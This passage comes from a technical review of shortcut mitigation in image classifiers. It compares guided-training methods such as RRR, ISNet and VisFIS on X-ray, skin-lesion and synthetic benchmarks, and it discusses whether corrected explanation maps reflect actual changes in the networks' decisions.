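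For tuberculosis, most of the positive training images came from Georgia, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova, and the healthy ones again came from Stanford. The test images, 383 with tuberculosis and 370 without, all came from Maryland and Shenzhen. This test is better controlled than the COVID-19 test because both classes come from the same two places. In the COVID-19 test, each class has its own sources, so features of the source could still raise or lower a network's score.

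| Network | COVID-19, macro F1 | COVID-19, AUC | Tuberculosis, macro F1 | Tuberculosis, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.546 | 0.808 | 0.566 | 0.576 |
| RRR | 0.550 | 0.775 | 0.663 | 0.728 |
| Extended GAIN | 0.466 | 0.724 | 0.599 | 0.676 |
| ISNet | 0.773 | 0.952 | 0.738 | 0.809 |
| Pipeline | 0.645 | 0.833 | 0.576 | 0.667 |
| Multi-task U-Net | 0.374 | 0.553 | 0.524 | 0.549 |
| Attention gates | 0.356 | 0.591 | 0.613 | 0.717 |
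| Vision transformer | 0.460 | 0.683 | 0.526 | 0.558 |

The ISNet performed best on both diseases. Its lead on COVID-19 came mainly from the pneumonia images, of which it identified 1,210 correctly, compared with 604 for the pipeline, 576 for RRR and 381 for the unguided network. It also mislabelled 7 images as COVID-19, compared with 485 for the pipeline and 751 for the unguided network. The pipeline correctly identified more healthy people, 296 of 370 against the ISNet's 210. Since all the pneumonia test images came from one institution, some feature of those images other than the disease may have contributed to the ISNet's result.

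The pipeline came second on COVID-19 and RRR came second on tuberculosis. The pipeline's lead over RRR on COVID-19 was 0.095, well outside the margin of error, while RRR's lead on tuberculosis was 0.087, with overlapping margins. The settings may also have favoured RRR on tuberculosis. Its penalty weight there was a hundred times its weight for COVID-19 and was the one that worked best on X-rays from outside sources, which suggests that Bassi and colleagues looked at those scores when choosing it. They chose the pipeline's threshold using images from the training sources, and a better threshold would have brought the pipeline's score close to RRR's.

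On COVID-19, RRR was no better than the unguided network. The two had almost the same macro F1, and RRR's AUC was slightly lower.

The network with attention gates came last on COVID-19 by macro F1 but third on tuberculosis, where its AUC was clearly higher than the unguided network's. Yet in the planted-shape tests, it depended on the shapes at least as much as any other network. A better score at a new hospital is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores the background.

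Scores on new tuberculosis images from the training sources would have been a poor basis for choosing a network. The unguided network, attention gates and the multi-task U-Net all scored above 0.985. Extended GAIN scored 0.982, and the ISNet came fifth with 0.974.

### How fair the comparison was

Bassi and colleagues invented the ISNet and also trained the methods they compared it with, so they could have put more effort into their own. Their tuning procedure makes a large bias less likely. They trained each method on images with planted shapes and chose the settings that gave high scores without the shapes and a small gap between scores with and without them. They tried 21 weights for RRR, from 1 to 10²⁰, and 16 combinations of weights for extended GAIN. For the ISNet, they tried 12 combinations and then searched more finely around the best one.

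The ISNet's result held across a range of weights for the map loss. On dogs, the gap between tests closed once this loss had about 30 per cent of the total weight, and the scores stayed stable up to about 70 per cent. Above that, the network learned more slowly and its scores fell.

The pipeline may have been at a disadvantage on X-rays because its U-Net learned from lung masks generated by another U-Net, from an earlier study. Bassi and colleagues acknowledge that using the earlier U-Net directly might have improved the pipeline, but they wanted every method to learn from the same masks.

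The lack of pretraining is a bigger limitation. None of the networks that ignored the shapes scored above 0.56 on three dog breeds, while a pretrained ResNet-18 in the CAMAL experiments identified 37 breeds of cats and dogs with 73.9 per cent accuracy without guidance. VGG-19 and DenseNet121 are also old designs, from 2014 and 2017. A developer today would usually start from a pretrained network, which already has features for recognising objects and may need a shortcut less.

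Pretraining can matter a lot. In 2025, Aniraj and colleagues found that fine-tuning alone made DINOv2, a transformer pretrained without labels, more resistant to misleading backgrounds than any earlier specialised method in their comparison. A transformer of the same size pretrained on ImageNet did not have this advantage.

Masking still helped a pretrained transformer. Aniraj and colleagues also used ImageNet-9, a test with nine broad object classes in which each object is pasted onto a background from its own class or a random one. DINOv2 was 93.1 per cent accurate with matching backgrounds and 87.1 per cent with random ones, a gap of 6.0 points. With iFAM, their two-stage masking design, accuracy was 93.5 and 91.1 per cent, a gap of 2.4 points. Their baselines did not include a guidance loss such as RRR, so these results do not show whether guidance would have narrowed the gap as well.

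The ISNet seems to lose little accuracy when there is no strong shortcut to remove. Its average score was within the margin of error of an unguided DenseNet121's on face photographs without added shapes and on a large X-ray collection from a single source.

### An independent test of six methods

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods that change only the training. Four penalise the network for relying on a marked area: RRR, a version of RRR that uses Grad-CAM maps, a method based on influence functions and a method based on contextual decomposition. The fifth, HINT, rewards the network when its Grad-CAM map matches the foreground, much like the external supervision loss in extended GAIN. The sixth, counterexamples, uses no guidance loss and instead adds a copy of each training image in which random pixels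 replace the shortcut.

The masks in this study differ from those of Bassi and colleagues. All methods except HINT received masks that marked only the shortcut, not the whole background. Such masks give a method more help, but making them requires knowing where the shortcut is.

Friedrich and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers for Decoy MNIST and for Decoy Fashion-MNIST, which adds the same grey squares to small pictures of clothes. For photographs of skin lesions, they used a pretrained VGG-16. Some benign lesions in that collection have a coloured patch beside them, so they tested the network once on benign images with patches and once on benign images without, using the same malignant images both times. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the time for 50 passes through Decoy MNIST:

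| Method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST | Skin, with patches | Skin, without patches | Training time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 78.9 | 58.3 | 93.0 | 88.4 | 96 |
| RRR | 98.8 | 89.4 | 94.2 | 88.1 | 492 |
| RRR with Grad-CAM | 97.4 | 78.6 | 92.3 | 88.4 | 291 |
| Influence functions | 99.1 | 87.6 | 94.5 | 80.3 | 1,009 |
| Contextual decomposition | 97.1 | 76.7 | 92.3 | 87.9 | 451 |
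| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 92.8 | 87.7 | 286 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 92.6 | 87.5 | 178 |

Networks trained without the squares reached 98.8 per cent on digits and 89.1 per cent on clothes, so RRR recovered all the lost accuracy on both. This fits the view that RRR works in small networks but less well in deep ones, although the images and masks also differed between the two studies.

Training with counterexamples did nearly as well as RRR, took less than twice as long as ordinary training, and needed no explanation map. Bassi and colleagues did not include a method like this, so it is unclear how it would compare with the ISNet. Counterexamples needed many more masks than RRR, which corrected the network with a few dozen, and depended more on their accuracy. When the masks covered only half of each square, counterexamples improved accuracy on digits by 6.7 points instead of 20.0,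 while RRR improved it by 19.6 instead of 19.9.

HINT failed completely on the clothes, much as extended GAIN failed on dogs, but it gained 21 points there when its masks covered only half of each object. The failure with full masks may therefore be due to unstable training or a poorly chosen weight rather than a basic limit of the method.

As a check, Friedrich and colleagues also gave each method masks that marked an irrelevant area. These masks should have no effect. RRR's accuracy on digits rose by only 3.3 points, within the variation between runs. Contextual decomposition gained 17.8 points, almost as much as the 18.2 it gained with correct masks, so most of its improvement did not come from the information in the masks. Influence functions lost 22 points on average, and their results varied greatly between runs.

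None of the methods improved accuracy on images of skin lesions without patches. The unguided network was 4.6 points more accurate on images with patches than on those without. This difference was 3.9 points with Grad-CAM guidance, 6.1 with RRR and 14.2 with influence functions. It is only a rough measure of reliance on the patches, because benign lesions with patches may be easier to classify for other reasons. Ghitu and colleagues later found that RRR helped on the hardest group of ISIC photographs. The choice of test images may explain part of the disagreement, since the unguided network in the earlier study was 88.4 per cent accurate on images without patches.

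In a last experiment, Friedrich and colleagues trained a network without guidance for 50 passes, so that it learned to use the squares, and then switched each method on. RRR, its Grad-CAM version, HINT and counterexamples corrected the network, but influence functions and contextual decomposition did not. A developer who discovers a shortcut late may therefore not have to retrain from scratch, at least with a small network.

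### Costs

Guided training requires extra work during development, while the pipeline requires extra computation for every image, so the better choice can depend on how often the classifier will run and on what hardware.

Training times are only roughly comparable between studies. The table's figures for RRR, Grad-CAM guidance and counterexamples come from the small network Friedrich and colleagues used. Estimates can vary widely even for a single method. Training the ISNet took about 5 times as long as ordinary training with three classes in the original study, but about 16 times as long with two classes in Bassi and colleagues' study introducing Faster ISNet.

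| Approach | Training time or work | Extra work per image after training | Masks | Resistance to background cues in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | About 5 times ordinary training | None | For training; a few dozen were enough for digits | Strong in small networks, partial in deep ones |
| Grad-CAM guidance, including extended GAIN | About 3 times | None | For training | Good on boats and water, poor against shapes on dogs |
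| Counterexamples | About 2 times | None | For training, marking the shortcut itself | Strong on digits and clothes |
| ISNet | About 5 to 16 times with two or three classes, more with many | None | For training | Shapes had almost no effect |
| Faster ISNet | 10 to 26 times, for any number of classes | None | For training | Planted shortcuts had almost no effect |
| Pipeline | Two networks, trained separately | A full segmentation network | For training the segmenter, which then draws its own | Shapes had almost no effect; weak on tuberculosis |
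| Two-stage transformer (iFAM) | Two transformers, trained together | About 30 per cent more operations if the program skips deleted patches | None | Strong on birds with new backgrounds |
| Multi-task U-Net | One network with two losses | The segmentation branch, if in use | For training | Weak |
| Attention gates | Slightly more than ordinary training | Very little | None | None against planted shapes |
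| Ordinary vision transformer | No additional cost | None | None | Partial, with low accuracy when trained from random parameters |

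## Whether a corrected map means changed behaviour

Guided training optimises the match between a network's explanation map and a mask, so a better match afterwards shows only that the optimisation worked. The network may still rely on the shortcut, and several studies have measured both the match and this reliance in the same networks.

### Plausibility, fidelity and reliance

An explanation map's plausibility is how well it agrees with the region a person marked, and its fidelity is how well it identifies what the network's output depends on. Reliance is a property of the network rather than the map. It is how much the network's answers depend on the object, the background or a particular shortcut. If a network diagnoses patients from a corner marker, a map that highlights the lungs has high plausibility but low fidelity, and a map that highlights the marker has the reverse.

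A map can become more plausible without any change in the network's decisions. Suppose a network uses only a background marker with brightness b, so its score is s = b. Its input gradient is 1 at the marker and 0 on the object. Now suppose that two neighbouring pixels on the object, f₁ and f₂, have the same brightness in every photograph, and that training changes the score to

s = b + 100 × (f₁ − f₂)

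The second term is zero for every photograph, so the scores stay the same and the marker still determines them. But the gradient is now 1 at the marker, 100 at f₁ and −100 at f₂. Ignoring signs, the object's share of the map has risen from 0 to 99.5 per cent.

The RRR penalty would not fall, because the gradient at the marker is still 1, but a loss that measures only the share of the map on the object would fall almost to zero. Fidelity tests can also mislead here. If both object pixels have a brightness of 0.6, blanking out f₁ alone lowers the score by 60, which makes the new map look accurate, but blanking out both pixels together leaves the score unchanged.

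### A test with three kinds of shortcut

In 2026, Dembinsky and colleagues measured accuracy, reliance, plausibility and fidelity in the same networks. They pasted items of clothing from Fashion-MNIST onto photographs from CIFAR-10. The task was to name the item. They planted one of three shortcuts:

- a coloured square in the top left corner
- a background photograph whose subject depended on the item
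- a colour tint over the whole image.

The shortcut matched the item in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of the training images. One test set had the same percentage, and another had randomly assigned shortcuts. The networks were a ResNet18 trained from random parameters and a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet.

Dembinsky and colleagues took four training objectives from a method for answering questions about images, which Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, had proposed. Each objective adds one term to the classification loss:

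| Objective | Added term |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Classification loss on a foreground-only view, with the object on a plain background |
| Uncertainty | Penalty for a confident answer when a disc covers the object |
| Invariance | Share of the input gradient map outside the object |
| Alignment | 1 minus the cosine similarity between the input gradient map and the mask |

Sufficiency and uncertainty use the mask to alter the training images, without using an explanation map. Invariance and alignment act on a normalised explanation map, so a network cannot satisfy them by shrinking all its gradients, as it can with RRR.

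Training on foreground-only views raised accuracy on images with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Invariance and alignment raised this accuracy by at most 1.6 points, although they increased the share of the map on the object by up to 14 points. Gains were largest where the shortcut was strong and were not noteworthy without one. Some of the networks that improved on random shortcuts lost accuracy on images that kept the training shortcut, as expected when a network stops using a useful cue.

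To measure reliance, Dembinsky and colleagues tested the networks on images that contained only the object or only the shortcut:

foreground preference = foreground-only accuracy − shortcut-only accuracy

A network that gets 60 per cent of the objects and 90 per cent of the shortcuts right, for example, has a preference of −30 points. The unguided ResNet18 relied mainly on the square at all three strengths. With backgrounds and tints, it relied mainly on the object when the shortcut was weak, and increasingly on the shortcut as the shortcut got stronger.

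Sufficiency produced the most reliable shift towards the object, again mostly for squares and strong background shortcuts. Part of this shift may come from familiarity, because the foreground-only test images look like the extra training views, but familiarity can't explain the accuracy gains on complete images.

Sufficiency works because a network that depends on the square misclassifies the foreground-only view, which raises its classification loss. Invariance and alignment never give the network an image without the square.

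Sufficiency gave smaller and less consistent gains on the colour tint. The tint also covers the object, so erasing the background leaves part of the shortcut in place. Invariance and alignment did comparatively better on the tint, but their gains were still smaller than sufficiency's best gains on squares and backgrounds.

### Plausible maps and faithful maps

The improvement in plausibility depended on how Dembinsky and colleagues computed the map. They trained on input gradients and then tested six kinds of map. The three based on gradients improved clearly. The other three, which hide parts of the image and record how the output changes, improved by a smaller amount and less consistently. If a network had really shifted its reliance to the object, both groups of maps should show the shift.

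Their fidelity test removes pixels in steps of 5 per cent, once from the highest-rated down and once from the lowest-rated up. At each step it records whether the network's prediction is still the original one. If the map is faithful, the prediction changes quickly in the first run and slowly in the second. The score adds up the difference between the two runs, with more weight on early steps. With 20 steps, the first has a weight of 1 and the tenth a weight of 0.17.

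No objective consistently raised the maps' fidelity score. Invariance and alignment sometimes raised it for gradient-based maps, while sufficiency often lowered it. With the strongest background shortcut, sufficiency improved the ResNet's accuracy and foreground preference but lowered fidelity for all six kinds of map.

With the strongest square, combining all four objectives produced a similar conflict, improving accuracy, foreground preference and plausibility but lowering fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training shifted the maps towards the object more than it shifted the network's behaviour, so the maps no longer showed the remaining reliance on the square. Fidelity measures the quality of the explanation, so an unguided network can score well with a map that correctly highlights the shortcut it uses.

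The experiment's use of synthetic images and shortcuts limits these conclusions. Training used only input-gradient maps, so the results don't apply directly to LRP or Grad-CAM. Dembinsky and colleagues also chose each objective's weight by accuracy on the random-shortcut test and reported the gains on the same test, which makes them look somewhat larger than they would on fresh data.

The weights tested may have been too low to give invariance a fair test. The highest was 1, and the invariance term was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the classification loss, especially for the ViT. Dembinsky and colleagues considered the range sufficient because small weights already changed the maps and larger ones added little. That is good evidence about the maps, but a stronger penalty might still have changed the decisions.

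### X-rays: better generalisation without better maps

Earlier experiments on medical images had found a similar split. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) began with synthetic images containing one or two crosses. A box in one of the lower corners indicated the correct number of crosses in training but the wrong number in testing. Methods that moved the saliency maps away from the box also improved the predictions.

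They then built two X-ray tasks, each with a shortcut that reversed at test time. In the first, networks had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90 per cent of the ill patients in training came from one of two hospital collections. The mask hid only the edges of the image. In the second, networks had to detect pneumonia, and 90 per cent of the ill patients had X-rays taken from the same direction. The masks in this task were boxes around the affected areas.

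Besides RRR and GradMask, the comparison included two methods that need no map during training. One trains on images with shuffled background pixels. The other, ActDiff, shows the network each image with and without a shuffled background and penalises differences between its internal representations of the two. Overlap in the table is between the mask and the highest-rated pixels:

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
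|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Shuffled backgrounds | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

The heart results varied so much between runs that the gains in AUC are uncertain. The pneumonia results are clearer. ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while its maps got slightly worse. GradMask had the best maps but raised the AUC only to chance level.

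Viviano and colleagues suggest that a convolutional filter learned inside the mask can also respond to similar patterns outside it, so a map may highlight the background even when training has discouraged the model from using it. They caution that their datasets were small and their shifts large. When the direction of the X-ray did not predict pneumonia, ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60, so its benefit depended on having a shortcut to remove.

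### Random guidance that helped as much as real guidance

Even when guidance improves accuracy, the masks may not be the reason. In visual question answering, a network receives a picture and a question such as "What colour is the banana?" It can often guess "yellow" without using the picture. In the VQA-CP dataset, the frequency of each answer differs between training and testing, so this kind of guessing fails.

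HINT and SCR, two guidance methods, train such networks to be more sensitive to image regions that people consider relevant. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with misleading guidance. One version swapped the importance of relevant and irrelevant regions, and others assigned importance at random. Accuracy on the test set, in per cent, was:

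| Guidance | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant regions | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Fixed random regions | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| New random regions at every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences between relevant, irrelevant and random guidance were not statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, meaning that the extra loss made it harder for the network to fit the training answers. Training accuracy fell from 84.0 to 73.9 per cent with HINT. On a related dataset where the answers did not shift, HINT lowered validation accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3 per cent.

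They tested this explanation with a loss that pushed the score of every possible answer towards zero. The loss used no information about the images, yet applying it to a fixed 1 per cent of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9 per cent.

Relevant guidance did affect the maps. Networks trained on it based more of their correct answers on relevant regions than networks trained on random guidance, but with HINT the share was still only 30 per cent. The result applies most directly to shortcuts in the question, which any regularisation may weaken, rather than to a background marker in an image.

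*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) disputes the broader conclusion. The VQA networks receive a list of image features that often misrepresents the picture, so the object the guidance refers to may be missing from the input. When Reich and Schultz corrected the test conditions, they found that the guidance methods could be much more effective.

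Control experiments on image classifiers have given mixed results. Friedrich and colleagues found that masks of irrelevant areas hardly helped RRR but helped contextual decomposition almost as much as correct masks did. Shuffled fixation maps also reproduced part of the change in a vision transformer's attention.

### Why the map does not determine the decision

RRR checks the gradient only at the training images, and saturation can hide a shortcut from it completely. Suppose a marker is either absent (b = 0) or fully bright (b = 1) in the training images, and the network's score is

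s = 3b² − 2b³

The score rises from 0 to 1 when the marker appears. Its derivative, 6b(1 − b), is zero at both b = 0 and b = 1, so the RRR penalty is zero on every training image even though the marker alone determines the score.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result for Gaussian processes, which fit smooth curves to data. The derivative with respect to a shortcut feature is required to be zero at every training point. The paper's lower bound on how much the fitted function can still change with that feature is small only if the function is very smooth. Making a network that smooth usually requires strong weight decay, which also makes it harder for the network to learn from the object.

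Maps have a second weakness, which is that they can depend on behaviour that training does not fix. Real images cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs, since most combinations of pixel values look like noise and never occur. Training fixes the network's output on real images, but not how the output would change in directions that lead away from them. The term 100 × (f₁ − f₂) in the earlier example uses one such direction.

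Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that, for any classifier and any chosen map, another classifier exists that gives the same output on all real data but produces almost exactly the chosen map. If the data vary in d independent ways and each image has D values, the mean squared error between the chosen map and the one produced is at most d/D after rescaling. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so if such photographs varied in only 30 independent ways, the error would be at most about 0.01.

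They illustrate the idea with a bank whose loan score weights the applicant's gender at 0.9 and income at 0.1. The bank also uses the tax paid as an input, which is always 40 per cent of income. It can then add 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score without changing any decision, since the term is always zero. The gradients for income and tax become so large that gender appears unimportant.

Anders and colleagues trained image networks to keep their original outputs while producing maps in the shape of the number 42. The maps closely matched the target on test images, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent. One network could produce misleading maps for three gradient-based methods at once.

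The theorem also covers the epsilon rule of LRP, which the ISNet uses. It proves that a network can have a clean map and an unchanged shortcut, but not that guided training will produce such a network. Anders and colleagues deliberately preserved the old outputs, whereas a guided network can stop using the shortcut. The ISNet's stable scores with misleading shapes suggest that it did stop. In the spurious mapping found with Grad-CAM, however, ordinary guided training produced a network that kept the shortcut.

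One remedy is to remove the part of the map that points away from real images. In the example with f₁ and f₂, this would delete the two large gradients and leave the one at the marker. Anders and colleagues found such maps much harder to manipulate, but estimating which directions stay among real images took about 48 hours on four graphics cards for CIFAR-10. They describe doing this for larger images as computationally demanding and unsolved.

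### Penalising the change in the answer

Training can also avoid the map and test the decision directly. Heo and colleagues alter the background and penalise the network if its classification gets worse:

total loss = loss on the image + α × largest loss on any version with a slightly altered background

As with R4, the program can only approximate the largest value. Heo and colleagues tried averaging over random noise, searching step by step for a harmful change, and calculating bounds that cover every allowed change. They also combined the last two with RRR. The results give accuracy in per cent for the worst group of test images:

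| Method | Decoy digits | Plants | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| RRR | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Search | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Bounds | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Search and RRR | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Bounds and RRR | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

Searching for a harmful change beat RRR on all three datasets. The combinations helped most on the digits, where the decoy filled half of each image and every pixel in it revealed the correct label.

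Heo and colleagues show why adding random noise to the background works poorly when the background is large. Suppose D background features each predict the answer exactly, while one foreground feature predicts it with an error of variance 1/K. A linear model trained with background noise gives the foreground feature a weight of K/(K + D). If K is 100, the weight is 0.91 with 10 background features but only 0.10 with 900, because the noise averages out across many features.

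The gradients on the digits suggest why the combinations worked. With RRR, the typical background gradient was only 0.0023, but this was still 26 per cent of the foreground gradient. With bounds, it was 6.7, but only 5 per cent of the foreground gradient. RRR had reduced sensitivity everywhere, while the bounds had shifted it towards the digit without removing the background's influence. Combining the two lowered both the background gradient and its ratio to the foreground gradient.

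R4 is a compromise between the two approaches because it penalises a map, but does so on many altered versions of each image. In the curved example, s = 3b² − 2b³, changing the marker's brightness from 1 to 0.9 reveals a gradient of 0.54 that RRR misses. Ghitu and colleagues also show that if the background gradient stays below δ for every background change of size up to ε, such a change can alter the output by at most δε(1 + ε/2). With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, this limit is about 0.06.

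Such a guarantee makes it much harder for a network to produce a correct map while still relying on the shortcut, but it covers only input changes up to the chosen size. Completely removing a bright marker may be a larger change than any used in training.

### Targets from physics, and several objectives together

Another reply is that guidance fails when its target describes the task poorly. An object's outline shows where the object is, but the useful evidence may be elsewhere. Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025), in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, took their target from physics. Their network has to locate the tip of a crack in a metal surface from measurements of how the surface moves under load. An unguided network tended to follow the crack path, where the measurements often contain errors.

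Fracture theory predicts how stress spreads around a crack tip. Talies and colleagues calculated this stress field for each sample and trained the network's Grad-CAM map to match the areas of high stress. They first trained for 30 passes without guidance, because a guidance loss is of little use until the network produces meaningful maps. They report that guidance towards the stress field improved generalisation.

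As controls, they also trained networks to highlight a small square in the bottom right corner, or in both right-hand corners, where there should be little useful information. The maps moved towards these targets too, though they matched them much less closely, and the networks still predicted well. A good target may therefore help, but a network can perform its task well even when its map highlights the wrong place.

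VisFIS relies on a combination of objectives. Ying and colleagues trained networks on all four objectives, using human or computer-generated annotations of the relevant objects, and tested them on questions with a shifted distribution of answers. They also included the random control that had undermined HINT and SCR. Accuracy was, in per cent:

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
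| No guidance | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Hiding random objects | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| VisFIS | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random annotations | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

Random annotations lowered accuracy on all three datasets, so the gains came from the information in the annotations. On CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes, alignment alone added 4.8 points and sufficiency alone added 4.1, while all four objectives together added 7.0. Alignment did much better here than in the 2026 study on clothing, but the two studies differ in task, shortcut and type of input, so it is hard to say why. In the 2026 study, the benefits of the objectives also did not reliably add up when combined, although Dembinsky and colleagues did not tune the objectives' weights jointly.

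The VisFIS maps did not become more plausible. On CLEVR-XAI, their rank correlation with the annotations was 0.23, compared with 0.29 without guidance and 0.37 with alignment alone, yet VisFIS was the most accurate of the three. Ying and colleagues found that plausibility correlated with correct answers only when the map was also faithful. Among the most faithful maps, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5 per cent for the least plausible to about 90 per cent for the most plausible. Among unfaithful maps, it barely changed with plausibility.

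### Checks for a claim of success

Networks with the same map can behave differently, so showing that guidance removed a shortcut requires a test that changes the shortcut. The most direct evidence is high and similar scores on the biased, standard and deceiving tests. Testing on images with only the object or only the shortcut can then show what has changed, preferably using a background fill that was not used in training.

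Such diagnostic images do not replace testing a model under a shift. Ying and colleagues tested whether similar measures could predict which of their networks would do best under a shift. In-distribution accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy under the shift, and adding the diagnostic measures did not improve the prediction. In-distribution accuracy cannot safely replace the test either, because a shortcut can raise it.

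Controls are needed to find out what caused an improvement. Training with the same loss and random masks shows how much of the gain comes from regularisation. Training on images that the real masks have reduced to the foreground shows whether using the explanation map adds anything to this simpler use of the masks. Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting training accuracy, since a sharp fall suggests that the extra loss mainly interfered with learning.

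The images used to choose the guidance weight should be separate from those used for the final test. If the developer knows what the shortcut is, both sets can include images where it fails. Otherwise, the developer can plant a different shortcut, as was done for the ISNet, and then confirm the result on data from new sources.

Maps can still help people find possible shortcuts, but a map that highlights a marker does not prove that the network uses it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs with a translucent watermark that appeared mostly on dogs, equally often on both, or not at all. All five kinds of map they tested, including LRP with the epsilon rule, highlighted the watermark in test images however the network had been trained. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained more than 45 per cent of the variation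 in how strongly the maps highlighted that area, while the watermark's link with the class in training explained at most 3 per cent.

Classification performance distinguished the networks much better. On test images where the watermark appeared equally often on cats and dogs, networks trained with the shortcut had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.89 for those trained with evenly distributed watermarks.

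## Shortcuts that a foreground mask cannot separate

Almost every method described so far assumes that the wanted and unwanted evidence lie in different pixels, so that a mask can keep one and exclude the other. This is true of a triangle in the corner of a dog photograph, but not of a shortcut that lies inside the object or covers the whole image, as the colour tint did in the clothing experiments. A foreground mask can also exclude legitimate evidence in the background.

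### Traces across the whole image

JPEG compression, resizing, sharpening, and the camera's lens and exposure settings all leave faint patterns in pixel values. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, August 2026) examined whether image networks use these patterns to recognise objects.

Traces of camera and JPEG settings can act as shortcuts only if they are related to the labels. For example, in a large web collection of captioned photographs, pictures of football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. In ImageNet, the association between JPEG settings and object class is weak, at 0.047 in the version with 1,000 classes and 0.067 in the version with about 21,000, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to the traces, but the two versions also differ in size and number of classes,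 so the stronger association may not be the cause.

A controlled experiment by Stojnić and colleagues gives better evidence. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings, compressed a chosen share of its images with that setting and the rest with random ones, and trained a ResNet50 from scratch. As the share rose, the JPEG setting became easier to predict from the network's features. So did resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not manipulated. When the link between class and setting was strong, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images compressed in the same way as the training images, as expected of a shortcut.

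To measure the effect in an ordinary ResNet50, they classified each test image by finding the stored images with the most similar features. In one run, only the stored images of the correct class had the same JPEG setting as the test image. In another, only those of the other classes did. Accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points between the runs, and by 4.2 points when they varied resizing instead. These effects are small compared with those of planted triangles, but they come from a standard dataset with no added shortcut.

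Stojnić and colleagues did not test masks, but erasing the background would not remove the compression trace from the object's own pixels. An explanation map could lie entirely on the object while the network relied on that trace.

They reduced the sensitivity without using location information. During training, they randomly changed colours, blurred images and converted some to greyscale. After training, they added a layer that transforms the network's features, and trained it to make a second classifier fail at identifying the JPEG setting. The two steps together cut the 2.7-point difference to 0.3 and the resizing difference to 0.7, while accuracy fell from 78.2 to 76.5 per cent. The random changes alone raised accuracy on sketches from 26.4 to 30.0 per cent, although training on greyscale images could help with sketches for other reasons.

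### Evidence from the wrong part of the object

An object mask does not distinguish between parts of the object. A mask of a single part, such as a bird's beak, could do so, but only if the network's features at the beak describe the beak. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues tested this in pretrained vision transformers in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (May 2026).

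They used bird photographs labelled with attributes of particular parts, such as the shape of the bill or the colour of the wing. They divided each bird into parts, took the network's features from one part at a time, and trained a simple classifier to predict all the labels from them. If features stay local, those from the head should predict head labels much better than those from the wing do. Part specificity is the average precision from the correct part minus that from the other parts. Average precision measures how well the classifier ranks images that have an attribute above those that don't.

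Some overlap between parts is natural, because a bird with a black head often has black wings. Aniraj and colleagues therefore compared masking each part late with masking it early, which here blocks all exchange between parts from the first layer. Any difference between the two results must come from information that moved between parts inside the network.

| Pretrained network | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
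|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

Early masking gave higher specificity than late masking in all seven networks that allowed the comparison, by a factor of 1.2 to 3.7 on birds and 4 to 15 on faces. With late masking, the wrong part of a face was almost as informative as the right one. The same movement of information makes Grad-CAM guidance fail, but here it happens within the foreground.

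A test on chest X-rays measured how often the part of the image that most strongly predicted a finding overlapped the area radiologists had marked for it. With RAD-DINO, a transformer pretrained on chest X-rays, early masking raised this from 53 to 62 per cent. The largest gain was for collapsed lungs, from 40 to 90 per cent, but all the scores for that condition are multiples of ten, which suggests there were only about ten cases.

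A two-stage model, similar to iFAM, was then trained to find the parts itself and process each one separately. Overlap was 76 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for a single-stage model. However, any contact between the two areas counted as overlap, and the two-stage model produced the largest parts, so their size may explain part of the gain. A variant with equally strict masks, but no gradient from the second stage to the part finder, reached only 56 per cent. The two-stage design roughly doubles the computation.

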